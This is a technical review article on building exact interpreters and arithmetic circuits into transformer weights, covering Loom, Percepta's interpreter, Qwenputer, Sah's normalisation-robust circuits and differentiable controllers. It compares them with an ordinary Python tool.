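*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), by Angeliki Giannou and colleagues, introduced the design that later systems build on. The network's input is a matrix that holds the whole state of a computer, with separate columns for memory, the program's instructions, and a scratchpad. One pass through the layers carries out one instruction and returns an updated matrix, which becomes the input for the next pass.

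The machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, with three addresses $a$, $b$ and $c$. It subtracts the number in cell $a$ from the number in cell $b$, and jumps to instruction $c$ if the result is zero or negative. To add $x$ to $y$, a program can use a spare cell that holds 0. It subtracts $x$ from the spare cell to get $-x$, subtracts that from $y$, and subtracts the spare cell from itself to reset it to 0. Like the similar instruction in Back de Luca and colleagues' proof, SUBLEQ is enough for any computation, but even simple operations such as addition take several instructions.

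Giannou and colleagues' released code uses ten layers for this instruction: one to fetch it, two to read the numbers, three to subtract, one to write the result and three to handle the jump. Turkcan points out that their paper describes 13. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) showed that 23 feed-forward layers can do the same without attention. Attention compares every column with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of columns, while the feed-forward version's computation grows only slightly faster than the number of columns.

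### Loom

Loom, which Turkcan released in April 2026, runs 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers. In the standard version, the state is a matrix of 155 rows and 1,024 columns. The scratchpad takes up 32 columns, 64 are memory cells and 928 hold instructions. Each memory cell stores an eight-bit number as eight entries, with +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. Ten entries in the scratchpad hold the program counter as a column number, and the program stops when the counter reaches column 0.

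The table follows one instruction that subtracts the number in one cell, 1, from the number in another, 3.

| Layer | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch | Copies the instruction at the program counter to the scratchpad | "Subtract", with two addresses |
| 2. Decode | Reads the cells and prepares two numbers for subtraction | 3 and 1 |
| 3. Indirect access | Follows an address stored in memory, if the instruction needs one, and rounds the two numbers | Rounding only |
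| 4. Execute | Subtracts | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 5. Write | Stores the result | 2 replaces 3 |
| 6. Branch | Checks whether to jump and adds 1 to the counter | No jump |
| 7. Select | Chooses the jump target or the next line | Next line |
| 8. Correct | Rounds memory and counter to exactly +1 or −1 | Errors removed |

Layer 1 uses attention to find the instruction. Each column stores its own number as ten entries of +1 or −1, and its score is the dot product of those entries with the counter's ten entries. The right column scores 10, and a column whose number differs in one bit scores 8. Loom multiplies the scores by 10 before applying softmax, so each of those near misses gets about two billionths of the right column's weight, which makes the normally soft lookup effectively exact.

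Only layer 4 does arithmetic, because the decoding layer turns every instruction into a subtraction. Adding 1 becomes subtracting −1, adding two numbers becomes subtracting the negative of the second, and copying a number becomes subtracting 0 from it. For logical operations such as AND, layer 2 works out the result and layer 4 subtracts 0 from it. Supporting more kinds of instruction therefore makes the decoding layer wider but does not require more layers.

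### Subtraction in one layer

Loom computes all the bits of a subtraction at once, whereas in school subtraction a borrow can travel from the last column to the first, one column at a time. Loom uses two's complement, the usual format for signed numbers, in which the leftmost bit has a negative place value. In three bits, 3 is 011, 1 is 001 and −2 is 110.

Let $\hat a_j$ and $\hat b_j$ be the bits of the two numbers as +1 or −1, with $j=0$ for the leftmost of $N$ bits. For each output bit $i$, the layer calculates

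$$D_i = \sum_{j=i}^{N-1} (\hat a_j - \hat b_j)\, 2^{N-2-j}$$

This is the difference between the two numbers if one keeps only bit $i$ and the bits to its right. With $P = 2^{N-1-i}$, the output bit, again as +1 or −1, is

$$r_i = 2\,\big(\mathbb{1}[D_i \ge -P] + \mathbb{1}[D_i \le -1] + \mathbb{1}[D_i \ge P]\big) - 3$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For 3 − 1 in three bits, the steps are:

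| Bit | Part of 3 | Part of 1 | $D_i$ | $P$ | $D_i \ge -P$ | $D_i \le -1$ | $D_i \ge P$ | $r_i$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 011 | 001 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Middle | 11 | 01 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The result is 010, which is 2. The second condition handles borrowing. For 1 − 3, the values of $D_i$ are −2, −2 and 0, and the formula gives 110, or −2.

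A feed-forward layer can compute each condition exactly with two hidden units, using ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. For an integer $t$, the difference $\text{ReLU}(t+1) - \text{ReLU}(t)$ is 1 if $t \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. For the condition $D_i \ge P$ in the middle row, $t = 2 - 2 = 0$, so the two units give $1 - 0 = 1$. Six units per bit are therefore enough. Turkcan proved the formula correct for any number of bits and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

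The trick works only if $D_i$ is a whole number, so layer 3 rounds the inputs first. Layer 8 also rounds memory and the program counter, moving any value within 0.1 of +1 or −1 to exactly that value. Without this correction, an error of 0.001 per instruction could add up to 0.1 after 100 instructions. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's sorting network relied on the same correction.

### What Loom can run

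A compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's instructions. It accepts loops, conditions and fixed-size arrays, and copies simple functions into the code that calls them. Turkcan's examples include bubble sort, the game Snake and a Sudoku solver. All 111 of Turkcan's tests passed, and the transformer always gave the same results as an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions.

The choice of instructions greatly affects program length. Without an instruction for writing to an address that is itself stored in memory, changing one element of an 81-element array took about 400 instructions, because the program had to compare the index with each possible value in turn. Adding that instruction reduced the count to four and shortened the Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

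Loom has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9% are zero and the rest take 27 different values. Larger programs need a larger matrix and have to be recompiled for it. The biggest version has 224 memory cells and 1,792 instructions. Some instructions also work correctly only under hidden conditions. For example, one instruction finds the cell that contains a given value. If two cells contain it, attention returns a blend of their addresses, which is not a valid address. The compiler relies on this not happening but does not check for it.

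### Percepta's growing trace

A language model can only add tokens to the end of a sequence, so it has no matrix to overwrite. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter that the company Percepta built to work within this limit. It runs WebAssembly, a low-level language that compilers can translate C programs into. The transformer receives the program as input tokens, then writes an execution trace one token at a time.

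When the machine computes 3 + 5, the trace records that it puts 3 on its stack, then 5, and then replaces both with 8. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. Entries in the trace never change, so if a program stores a new number in a memory cell, the old one stays in the sequence. To read the cell, the transformer has to find the most recent entry for that cell.

It also needs the current stack height and program line. Each entry records only a change, such as +1 when a number goes onto the stack. An attention head with equal keys averages the changes, and multiplying by the number of entries gives their sum. In the example, the changes are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, which multiplied by three entries gives a stack height of 1.

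### Finding an entry in logarithmic time

Normal attention compares the query with every earlier token, so each step gets slower as the trace grows. Percepta avoids this by giving each attention head keys and queries of only two numbers. An entry for address $j$ gets the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a lookup of address $i$ uses the query $(i, 1)$. The score is

$$(i,1)\cdot(2j,-j^2) = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

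which is largest when $j=i$. The minus sign is essential, although one copy of the post leaves it out. For $i = 2$, the table gives the scores with and without it.

| Address $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key $(2j, -j^2)$ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Key $(2j, j^2)$ | 5 | 12 | 21 | 32 |

With the wrong sign, every lookup would return the highest address. Entries with the same address also have the same score, so the newest needs a slightly higher score. Subtracting slightly less in the second coordinate of later keys would provide this.

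The keys are points in the plane that lie on a hill-shaped curve. The score rises along the curve to the correct entry and then falls, so a search can compare two neighbouring points, discard the side that can't contain the maximum, and repeat. Searching a million entries takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million. The method requires the head to return the single best match rather than a softmax blend.

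Rounding must also preserve the margin of 1 between the right address and its neighbours. 32-bit floating-point numbers can't distinguish all neighbouring whole numbers above about 16.8 million, which is 4,096 squared, so longer address ranges need higher precision or another encoding.

Tzamos reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and runs of millions of steps. The interpreter ran a standard solving program that solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. The transformer is small, with seven layers and 18 attention heads per layer.

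*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent rebuild that supports the basic design. The rebuild has 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights, and its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program. At 50,000 entries, the fast lookup was 35 times faster than comparing all the keys. The rebuild is much smaller than Percepta's machine, so it confirms the method but not the speed or scale of the full system. Percepta's post left unclear whether the company had calculated its weights or trained them, but *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, a third-party reimplementation of the company's code, lists analytical weight construction among the original's components.

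### Comparing the two designs

| | Loom | Percepta's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the program | Columns of the state matrix | Tokens at the start of the sequence |
| Memory used | Fixed | Grows with every step |
| Time per step | Constant | Grows with the logarithm of the trace length |
| Size of a number | 8 bits | 32 bits |
| Reported speed | About 100 instructions per second on a desktop GPU | Over 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU, or at least 6,000 instructions |
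| Main limit | Few memory cells and instructions | Long runs need ever more storage |

Loom and Percepta's system both have weights that do not depend on the program, although Turkcan presents this as a difference between them. Percepta's programs are input tokens. The two systems differ instead in how they treat old states. Loom overwrites them and can run indefinitely in the same space, while Percepta keeps them all, so someone can inspect every step of a run.

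Loom's time per step is constant but large, because each step processes the whole matrix. One frame of Snake takes about 84 instructions, or most of a second. Turkcan therefore also offers faster ways to run the programs. In one demo based on a level of the game Doom, the enemies run on the ordinary interpreter. Both systems are far slower than a normal processor, which executes billions of instructions per second.

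*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) combines some advantages of both. The design turns keys and queries into strings of +1 and −1, and each query returns the newest entry whose key matches exactly. An ordinary computer can store these entries in a dictionary, where a new entry replaces the old one with the same key, so lookup time doesn't depend on sequence length, and storage grows with the number of different addresses instead of the number of steps. Brösamle proved that such a transformer can simulate a standard theoretical model of a computer, using a number of tokens per instruction proportional to the number of bits in a memory cell.

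### Whether gradients survive exact execution

If a program runs inside a transformer, gradients could in principle pass through it during training, whereas a call to an outside tool blocks them. The write-up of the rebuild on austegard.com suggests that this may decide whether compiled weights are more useful than an ordinary WebAssembly program. Software can compute a derivative for every operation in these networks, but many of the derivatives are zero.

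Suppose a lookup returns only the best match, and address 2 holds the number 8. A query for address 2 returns 8, and a small change to the stored number changes the output by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to the value is 1. But a query for address 2.1 also returns 8, so the derivative with respect to the address is zero, and gradient descent can't learn to read from a different cell. In Percepta's design, each step also ends by choosing a definite token, which has no useful derivative either.

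Tzamos suggests that a softmax over the few best matches could replace selecting only the best match, with little extra computation. That would restore a gradient, but also the conflict between precision and trainability. With scores of 3, 4 and 3 for addresses 1, 2 and 3, softmax gives the right entry only 58% of the weight, and sharpening the softmax would weaken the gradient again.

The output of Loom's rounding layer is flat near +1 and −1, so a small change to a stored bit disappears before the next instruction. The derivative of the final memory with respect to the program or the starting values is therefore zero, and gradient descent cannot adjust either. Numbers are no easier to adjust than instructions, because changing 3 to 4 means flipping three bits. Sheneman's exact interpreter could learn constants only because it stored them as ordinary floating-point numbers.

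Neither Tzamos nor Turkcan reports training anything through the compiled interpreter. Experiments on austegard.com came closer by training a network to imitate execution traces, but they did not involve passing a gradient through a compiled machine. The best network got 39 of 50 traces entirely right. It learned to fetch both numbers for an addition perfectly but could not add them reliably, while compiled weights for the same kind of network worked immediately.

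Exact lookups can be trained with a substitute gradient. Brösamle used the straight-through estimator when converting keys and queries to +1 and −1, and a soft version of the lookup that became sharper during training. Starting with exact lookups worked poorly because almost no query matched a key at first, so most outputs were zero. Even at the end of training, the gradient came from a softer version of the lookup than the one that produced the output. The largest language model trained this way has 834 million weights and predicts text about as well as a standard transformer with slightly more than half as many. Brösamle describes the method as a first attempt. Its lookups had to be learned from text, and no program was compiled into the weights.

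## Exact computation inside a language model or in a tool outside it

A compiled transformer like Loom executes programs exactly but cannot read a question or write a sentence. A language model can set up a calculation from a paragraph of text, but it often gets long multiplications wrong. Developers can let the language model call an ordinary interpreter, or they can build the exact computation into its layers.

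### Writing code for an ordinary interpreter

The usual method goes back to 2022, when Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced PAL, short for program-aided language models. PAL prompts a language model to write its solution to a word problem as a short Python program, which a normal Python interpreter then runs. For a problem about a florist who starts with 50 roses, sells 15 and picks 21 more, the model writes `50 - 15 + 21` and Python returns 56.

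Gao and colleagues compared this with letting the same model, OpenAI's Codex, reason in words and do its own arithmetic. Writing code raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.0% on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, and from 23.1% to 61.2% on a version with much larger numbers. When the model had to work out the output of its own code without an interpreter, it solved only about 23% of the original problems.

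Park (2026), in *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델*, describes the arrangement that has since become standard. The model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its input. Software outside the model runs the code, usually in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and inserts the result into the text, after which the model continues writing. The computation is exact, but someone has to set up and maintain the sandbox and the tool server.

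No gradient passes through the interpreter, and training doesn't need one if the model already writes good code. If the model doesn't, developers can sample many programs, run them, and reinforce the ones that give the right output. This is the score-function estimator again, and it works better here than on long digit sums because a fair share of the programs written by a language model trained on a lot of code already work.

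### Foundation models in place of trained perception

A pretrained model might supply the symbols as well as write the program. In a 2025 position paper, Stein and colleagues argue that foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, offer a better route to neuro-symbolic systems than training perception networks from scratch. The foundation model follows a prompt to extract symbols from an image or text, and a symbolic program computes the result from them.

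They see three problems with the older approach, in computation, data and programs. Scallop's slow training on handwritten formulas illustrates the computation problem, and the shortcuts that networks learned from 16 digit pairs illustrate the data problem. The problem with programs is that a DeepProbLog user has to write the rules and choose the symbols in advance, whereas a foundation model can draft both.

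Some of the evidence for their view comes from systems that skip joint training, such as the drone-landing system of Qian and colleagues. The digit-sum task is even easier, because current vision-language models can read handwritten digits without further training, so a prompt and one line of Python are enough. However, such a model has tens of thousands of times as many weights as a small digit reader.

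The first of three serious objections is that good final answers don't guarantee good symbols, as the invented symbols in Stein and colleagues' own tests showed.

A prompted model also usually returns one reading of the input with no reliable probabilities, so the program cannot weigh the alternatives. Suppose the digit in a Sudoku cell looks like it could be a 1 or a 7, and its row already has a 7. The program can choose the 1 if it receives probabilities for both digits, but if it receives only "7", it has to report that the puzzle has no solution.

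The last objection is that pretraining covers digits and everyday objects far better than unfamiliar data, such as the output of a new scientific instrument. If only the final answers for such data have labels, training a network through the program is one of the few ways to learn the symbols. The argument of Stein and colleagues is therefore strong for text and common images, which most of the field's standard tests use, but much weaker for specialised data.

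### A processor in front of a language model

The alternative is to put the interpreter inside the model. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) adds 11 compiled layers in front of the 32 original layers of Qwen3.5-4B, Alibaba's open-weight language model. The new layers carry out the instructions of a 32-bit RISC-V processor, a standard open design, so ordinary compilers can translate C programs into instructions for these layers.

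A processor needs memory. Instead of Loom's matrix or Percepta's growing trace, Qwenputer uses a component that Qwen3.5 already has. Three out of every four layers in the model use Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention. Each head in such a layer keeps a table of numbers, $S$, whose size stays the same however long the conversation gets. At every token $t$ the head updates the table and reads from it:

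$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\,\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down the whole table. The key $k_t$ selects where to write, $v_t$ is the new value, and the write strength $\beta_t$ controls how far the old value moves towards $v_t$. The query $q_t$ selects what to read, and $o_t$ is the result.

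In ordinary use all of these are soft, and the table holds a blurred summary of the text. Agrawal sets the gate and the write strength to 1 and uses keys with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each write replaces one row. Suppose the table has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and a write uses the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 1, 0). The new value minus the old second row is (1, 0, −1), and adding this difference to that row turns it into (1, 1, 0). The first row doesn't change. With the gate and write strength both set to 0.9, the second row would become (0.9, 0.99, 0.09), and the first would shrink to (0.9, 0, 0.9). Agrawal's settings amount to a Neural Turing Machine that always reads and writes a single row.

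In the processor that Park's article describes, each row of these tables stores one byte, bit by bit. The low bits of a memory address choose the head, and the remaining bits choose the row. The registers, the program counter and the call stack have their own heads. A gate of 0 for one token clears a head, and a gate of one half halves the stored values at every step, which makes a counter.

A compiler calculates the weights of all 11 layers from a circuit description of the processor. Attention heads look values up, feed-forward units do the arithmetic, and DeltaNet heads store the results. As the processor runs, the model generates its execution trace as tokens. One token identifies the row to write, the next contains the value, and a third ends the instruction. C programs average between 1.0 and 1.55 tokens per instruction.

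The processor passes the official RISC-V tests, and programs give the same results on it as in qemu, a widely used emulator. It ran 18 million consecutive instructions without an error. It can run C programs and MicroPython, a compact version of Python. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights*, it can also run the game Doom, though very slowly.

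Agrawal connected Qwen to the processor without any training. Qwen requests a calculation in the tool-call format it already uses, and the compiled layers run it and write the response. Agrawal insists that Qwenputer is not a tool or a sandbox. That is fair for the arithmetic, but Qwenputer still depends on a small outside program that loads the processor's basic software into the tables and hides the execution trace from Qwen's own layers.

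### Qwenputer against a Python tool

The most informative test is a comparison with the same model using an ordinary Python tool. Agrawal used sets of 40 arithmetic questions from DeepMind.

| Question set | Qwen alone | Qwenputer | Qwen with a Python tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Long chains of multiplication and division | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |

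Each question is worth 2.5 points, so Qwenputer and the Python tool never differ by more than one question. Over all 120 questions, Qwen alone got 87 right, Qwenputer 118 and the Python tool 117. Exact arithmetic clearly helps, but whether it happens inside the model or in an outside tool makes no measurable difference. The few remaining errors probably come from Qwen, which can send the wrong calculation even to a perfect processor.

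Agrawal's chart also shows a score of 100% on NUPA, another arithmetic test. Park points out that this result came from an earlier version of the project, which emulated CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s. technews (2026), in *Qwenputerの中身をほどく*, adds that the CHIP-8 version brought no real gain on GSM8K, where understanding the question matters more than the arithmetic. On some long calculations it did worse than Qwen alone because, according to the article, the model kept rechecking results that were already exact until it ran out of tokens.

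The processor also makes the model much larger. The complete weights file takes up 18.8 GB, while Qwen's own 4.2 billion weights need about 8.4 GB. Agrawal's download page, *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, lists 9 billion weights. Much of the increase is probably padding. The processor needs longer vectors between layers, so Qwen's original matrices have to be filled out with zeros to fit them.

### Arithmetic circuits that survive normalisation

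Qwenputer can run any program that fits in its memory, one instruction at a time. Sah built a narrower, faster circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers of up to six digits during the model's normal pass through its layers. Sah inserted this fixed circuit into two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen3.5-4B, without any training.

The main obstacle was normalisation, which ALTA's compiled transformers leave out. Before each attention or feed-forward step, a language model divides the vector at each token by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries. The vector also contains everything else the model is computing for that token, so the divisor varies between tokens by a factor of more than 250. A circuit that stores a 7 might get back 0.7 at one token and 14 at another. A compiled test of whether the number is at least 5 can then give the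 wrong result.

Sah's solution is to store a 1 next to the 7. Normalisation scales both by the same factor, so their ratio is still 7. The layers cannot divide one entry by another directly, but a sum over many hidden units comes very close:

$$\frac{v}{r} \approx \frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2} \sum_{k} \text{SiLU}\big(-e^{k\Delta}\, r\big)\,\big(-e^{k\Delta}\, v\big)$$

Here $v$ is the scaled 7 and $r$ is the scaled 1. These models' feed-forward layers already use the function $\text{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$. The units are copies of one another at different scales $e^{k\Delta}$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. If normalisation makes $v$ and $r$ ten times larger, each unit does roughly what a unit further along the axis did before, so the total hardly changes. With a spacing of $\Delta = 0.55$, using separate units instead of a continuous range adds an error of less than one part in 100,000.

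The circuit also disturbs the language model by changing the root mean square that normalisation divides by. In Qwen, the circuit lengthens each vector from 2,560 entries to 5,115, and most of the new entries are close to zero. The root mean square therefore falls to about 0.71 of its old value, and normalisation makes the language model's own entries 1.41 times too large. Sah multiplies the normalisation weights by $\sqrt{2560/5115} \approx 0.71$ to cancel this. Without the correction, accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell by 19 points in Granite and 54 in Qwen.

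Sah also tried to clear space in Granite's existing vectors instead of lengthening them. The arithmetic was still 97.5% accurate, but the model could no longer predict text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 14 to 1,743.

In Qwen, the circuit uses the same Gated DeltaNet layers as Qwenputer but sets the gate to 0 instead of 1. The layer then discards its table at every token and only copies values from the previous few tokens.

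The table compares the circuits with the original models and with LoRA fine-tuning on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The problems have one to six digits, and none appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With the compiled circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

Sah's headline figures are higher, at 99.17% for Granite and 100% for Qwen, but they count only the part of each answer that the circuit writes. The fine-tuning baseline was also weak. It ran for only 400 steps and made Qwen worse at arithmetic than before. A simple router that finds the expression in the text and passes it to Python was a stronger baseline. It scored 100% and added no weights.

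The circuit doesn't activate on anything outside its range, including division, chains of operations, decimals and numbers of seven digits or more. It never activated in tests on 11,134 texts where it should have stayed off. But it handles little of what makes word problems hard. On GSM8K, Granite's score rose from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%, so wrong arithmetic can't have been the main reason these models failed.

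An early version of Sah's Granite circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time, while Granite normally writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits. Accuracy on 60 word problems dropped from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but Granite misread the unfamiliar format, for instance by taking the digits for decimals. Writing the answers in Granite's usual chunks removed the loss. An exact result is useful only if the model can read it, and a Python tool normally returns text in a familiar form.

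The circuit in Qwen has only about 2.4 million non-zero weights, but storing it as part of an ordinary padded model still raises graphics processor memory use from 8.5 GB to 20.5 GB. Sah's software stores only the non-zero weights, which reduces this to 11.4 GB. With that software, reading a 2,048-token prompt takes 49% longer than in the original Qwen and 36% longer than in the original Granite. Developers often shrink models by rounding their weights to eight or four bits. This destroys the circuit, so it has to stay in higher precision while the rest of the model is rounded.

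### Compiling a small language model into a larger one

Agrawal later extended Qwenputer with a vector unit, which does the same arithmetic on several numbers at once. This version, QwenPU, can run a C program that implements a complete language model, stories260K, which has only 260,000 weights and writes children's stories. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, calculate that QwenPU needs about 25,000 tokens from the larger model, the host, for each character of a story.

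Chawla and Dhiman wanted to know whether a small model designed for compilation could avoid this. The difficulty is that the host's number format, bfloat16, can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256, and the sums inside an ordinary neural network don't stay within such limits. They therefore trained a story generator with small whole-number weights and limited the number of inputs to each hidden unit so that no sum can range over more than 511. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if its sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with the straight-through estimator.

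Two units of the host can reproduce each threshold exactly by taking the difference of two ReLU functions, as Loom does. A whole layer of the small model then fits into one feed-forward layer of the host, and a single pass produces the next character. The generator receives the last 16 characters. It also finds where the most recent few characters last occurred in the story and looks up which character followed them. It stores this information in Gated DeltaNet tables, much as Qwenputer stores its memory.

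The result needs one host token per character instead of 25,000. It predicts text less well than stories260K, despite having 5.7 million non-zero weights, about 22 times as many. On 2,000 stories not used in training, it scored 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 for stories260K, where lower is better. It therefore typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 45%, compared with 54%. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the thresholds, the short window and the simple way the first layer combines its inputs hurt its predictions, but they did not test these separately. The generated stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences.

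Needing 25,000 times fewer tokens doesn't make the system 25,000 times faster, because the two systems use different hosts and numbers of layers. On one mid-range graphics processor, the generator writes 85 to 90 characters per second when the software skips the host's original layers while a story is in progress. An earlier version that ran every layer wrote about seven per second.

In everyday use, the host first classifies each message as a request for a story or not. It was correct for 56 of 60 messages. Its four mistakes included sending requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower to the story generator.

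The storage requirements are hard to justify. The main version's host has 0.8 billion weights and takes up about 1.6 GB, while the combined model takes up 18.1 GB. With the 4-billion-weight host, the combined model takes up about 56 GB, compared with 26.7 GB for QwenPU. The story generator's weights would fit into a separate file of about 6 MB. Chawla and Dhiman do not claim that their system uses fewer resources or runs faster than a small model running next to the host, and they did not compare the two.

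### Internal computers that gradient descent can train

Agrawal, Sah, and Chawla and Dhiman all leave the compiled part fixed and don't train the language model through it, so they give up the one thing an outside interpreter can't provide, which is a gradient. Two other designs keep the internal computer differentiable so that gradients can pass through it.

In *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries*, Saldyt and Kambhampati attach a relaxed machine like that of Bunel and colleagues to the architecture of LLaMA 3, Meta's language model. One of the transformer's middle layers supplies the machine's starting values and selects a program from a library of compiled programs that are correct from the start. The machine also has an instruction for calling functions, which stores the current line number so that the program can return to it. The transformer only has to learn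 which program to call and with which inputs. Because the gradient passes through the program, the transformer can learn this from final answers, without examples of correct calls.

Their tests used transformers with two layers and 30 to 100 million weights, not LLaMA 3. On sentences such as "Add 3 and 4", with arithmetic that wraps around at 128, the transformer learned to use the built-in calculator with 99.2% accuracy. In the second task, the transformer had to call a ready-made program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it.

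| Recursion depth | Interpreter steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 49% |
| 2 | 16 | 48% |
| 3 | 24 | 3% |

The program was already correct, so the transformer only had to learn to pick out the inputs. It still failed at 24 steps, because the training signal had to travel back through the whole soft computation.

Saldyt and Kambhampati also compared two ways of building the calculator. Training through a lookup table reached perfect accuracy within one pass over the data, but a table covers only the numbers it contains. Arithmetic circuits handle larger numbers, but training through them did not converge. They suggest training with the table and then replacing it with the circuit, much as CTSketch replaces its tables with the real program. They don't propose replacing ordinary tool use entirely.

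The second design learns its program as well. Rafiuddin and Khan (2026), in *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers*, add a small controller to every second layer of a 12-layer transformer. The controller has eight registers and chooses between assigning a value, adding, comparing, branching and doing nothing. It makes the choice with a Gumbel-softmax and, like the differentiable Forth machine, blends the states that the different operations would produce:

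$$S' = \sum_{o} y_o\, \text{Sem}_o(S, r, v)$$

Here $y_o$ is the weight of operation $o$, $\text{Sem}_o$ is what that operation does to the state $S$, $r$ is the value read from the registers, and $v$ is the new value to write. A comparison of $a$ and $b$ returns $\sigma(\kappa(a-b))$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ sets how steep it is. With $\kappa = 10$, comparing 5 with 4 gives 0.99995, but comparing 5 with 4.9 gives only 0.73. Rafiuddin and Khan prove that the controller can follow any program with a limited number of steps. Their bound on the error grows with the number of steps and shrinks as the choices become sharper.

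The training lists had 10 to 80 numbers, and the test lists had up to 320. On the longest lists, the transformer with controllers sorted more than 90% correctly, while an ordinary transformer managed 35% to 45%. The controllers add only 5% to 7% to the computation. This is a strong result for length generalisation, but the proof does not explain it. The proof requires a number of layers proportional to the number of program steps, and this transformer has six controllers. Adding up 320 numbers, another of the tasks, takes 319 additions, so the attention layers must do most of the adding. For synthetic tasks like these, the training loss also includes the correct operation at each step, which an ordinary transformer doesn't receive.

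### When the inside route is worth it

So far, exact computation inside a language model has not been more accurate than a Python tool. Qwenputer matched one, and Sah's circuit was slightly less accurate. Computing inside the model also requires far more memory, and much of the engineering must be redone for each new model. Sah found, for example, that logic circuits failed in the last 18 layers of Google's Gemma 4 E4B because those layers reuse stored keys and values from earlier ones. A Python interpreter works with every model and takes almost no effort to update.

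The main practical argument for computing inside the model is that everything ships as one file, with no tool server to maintain. This is only partly true at present, because Qwenputer needs its driver, Sah's circuit needs special software to keep its memory use reasonable, and the story generator needs a program that routes requests to it. Someone who can install these can also install Python, which runs offline too.

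In theory, training is a better argument for computing inside the model, because a gradient could teach it from final answers alone when and how to compute. But the exact designs have flat steps that block the gradient, and in Saldyt and Kambhampati's tests the soft design stopped working somewhere between 16 and 24 steps. Sampling tool calls also works well for calculations that short, because a model finds a correct call by chance fairly often.

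That leaves short calculations in the middle of ordinary text, where calling a tool can take much longer than the calculation. Sah's type of circuit suits these best, because it computes the result within the model's normal pass and the model then finishes its sentence. In 50 tests of this kind, Granite continued correctly 98% of the time and Qwen 100%. But the circuit slows the model down on every token, even in text without arithmetic, so it is worth having only where such calculations are frequent.
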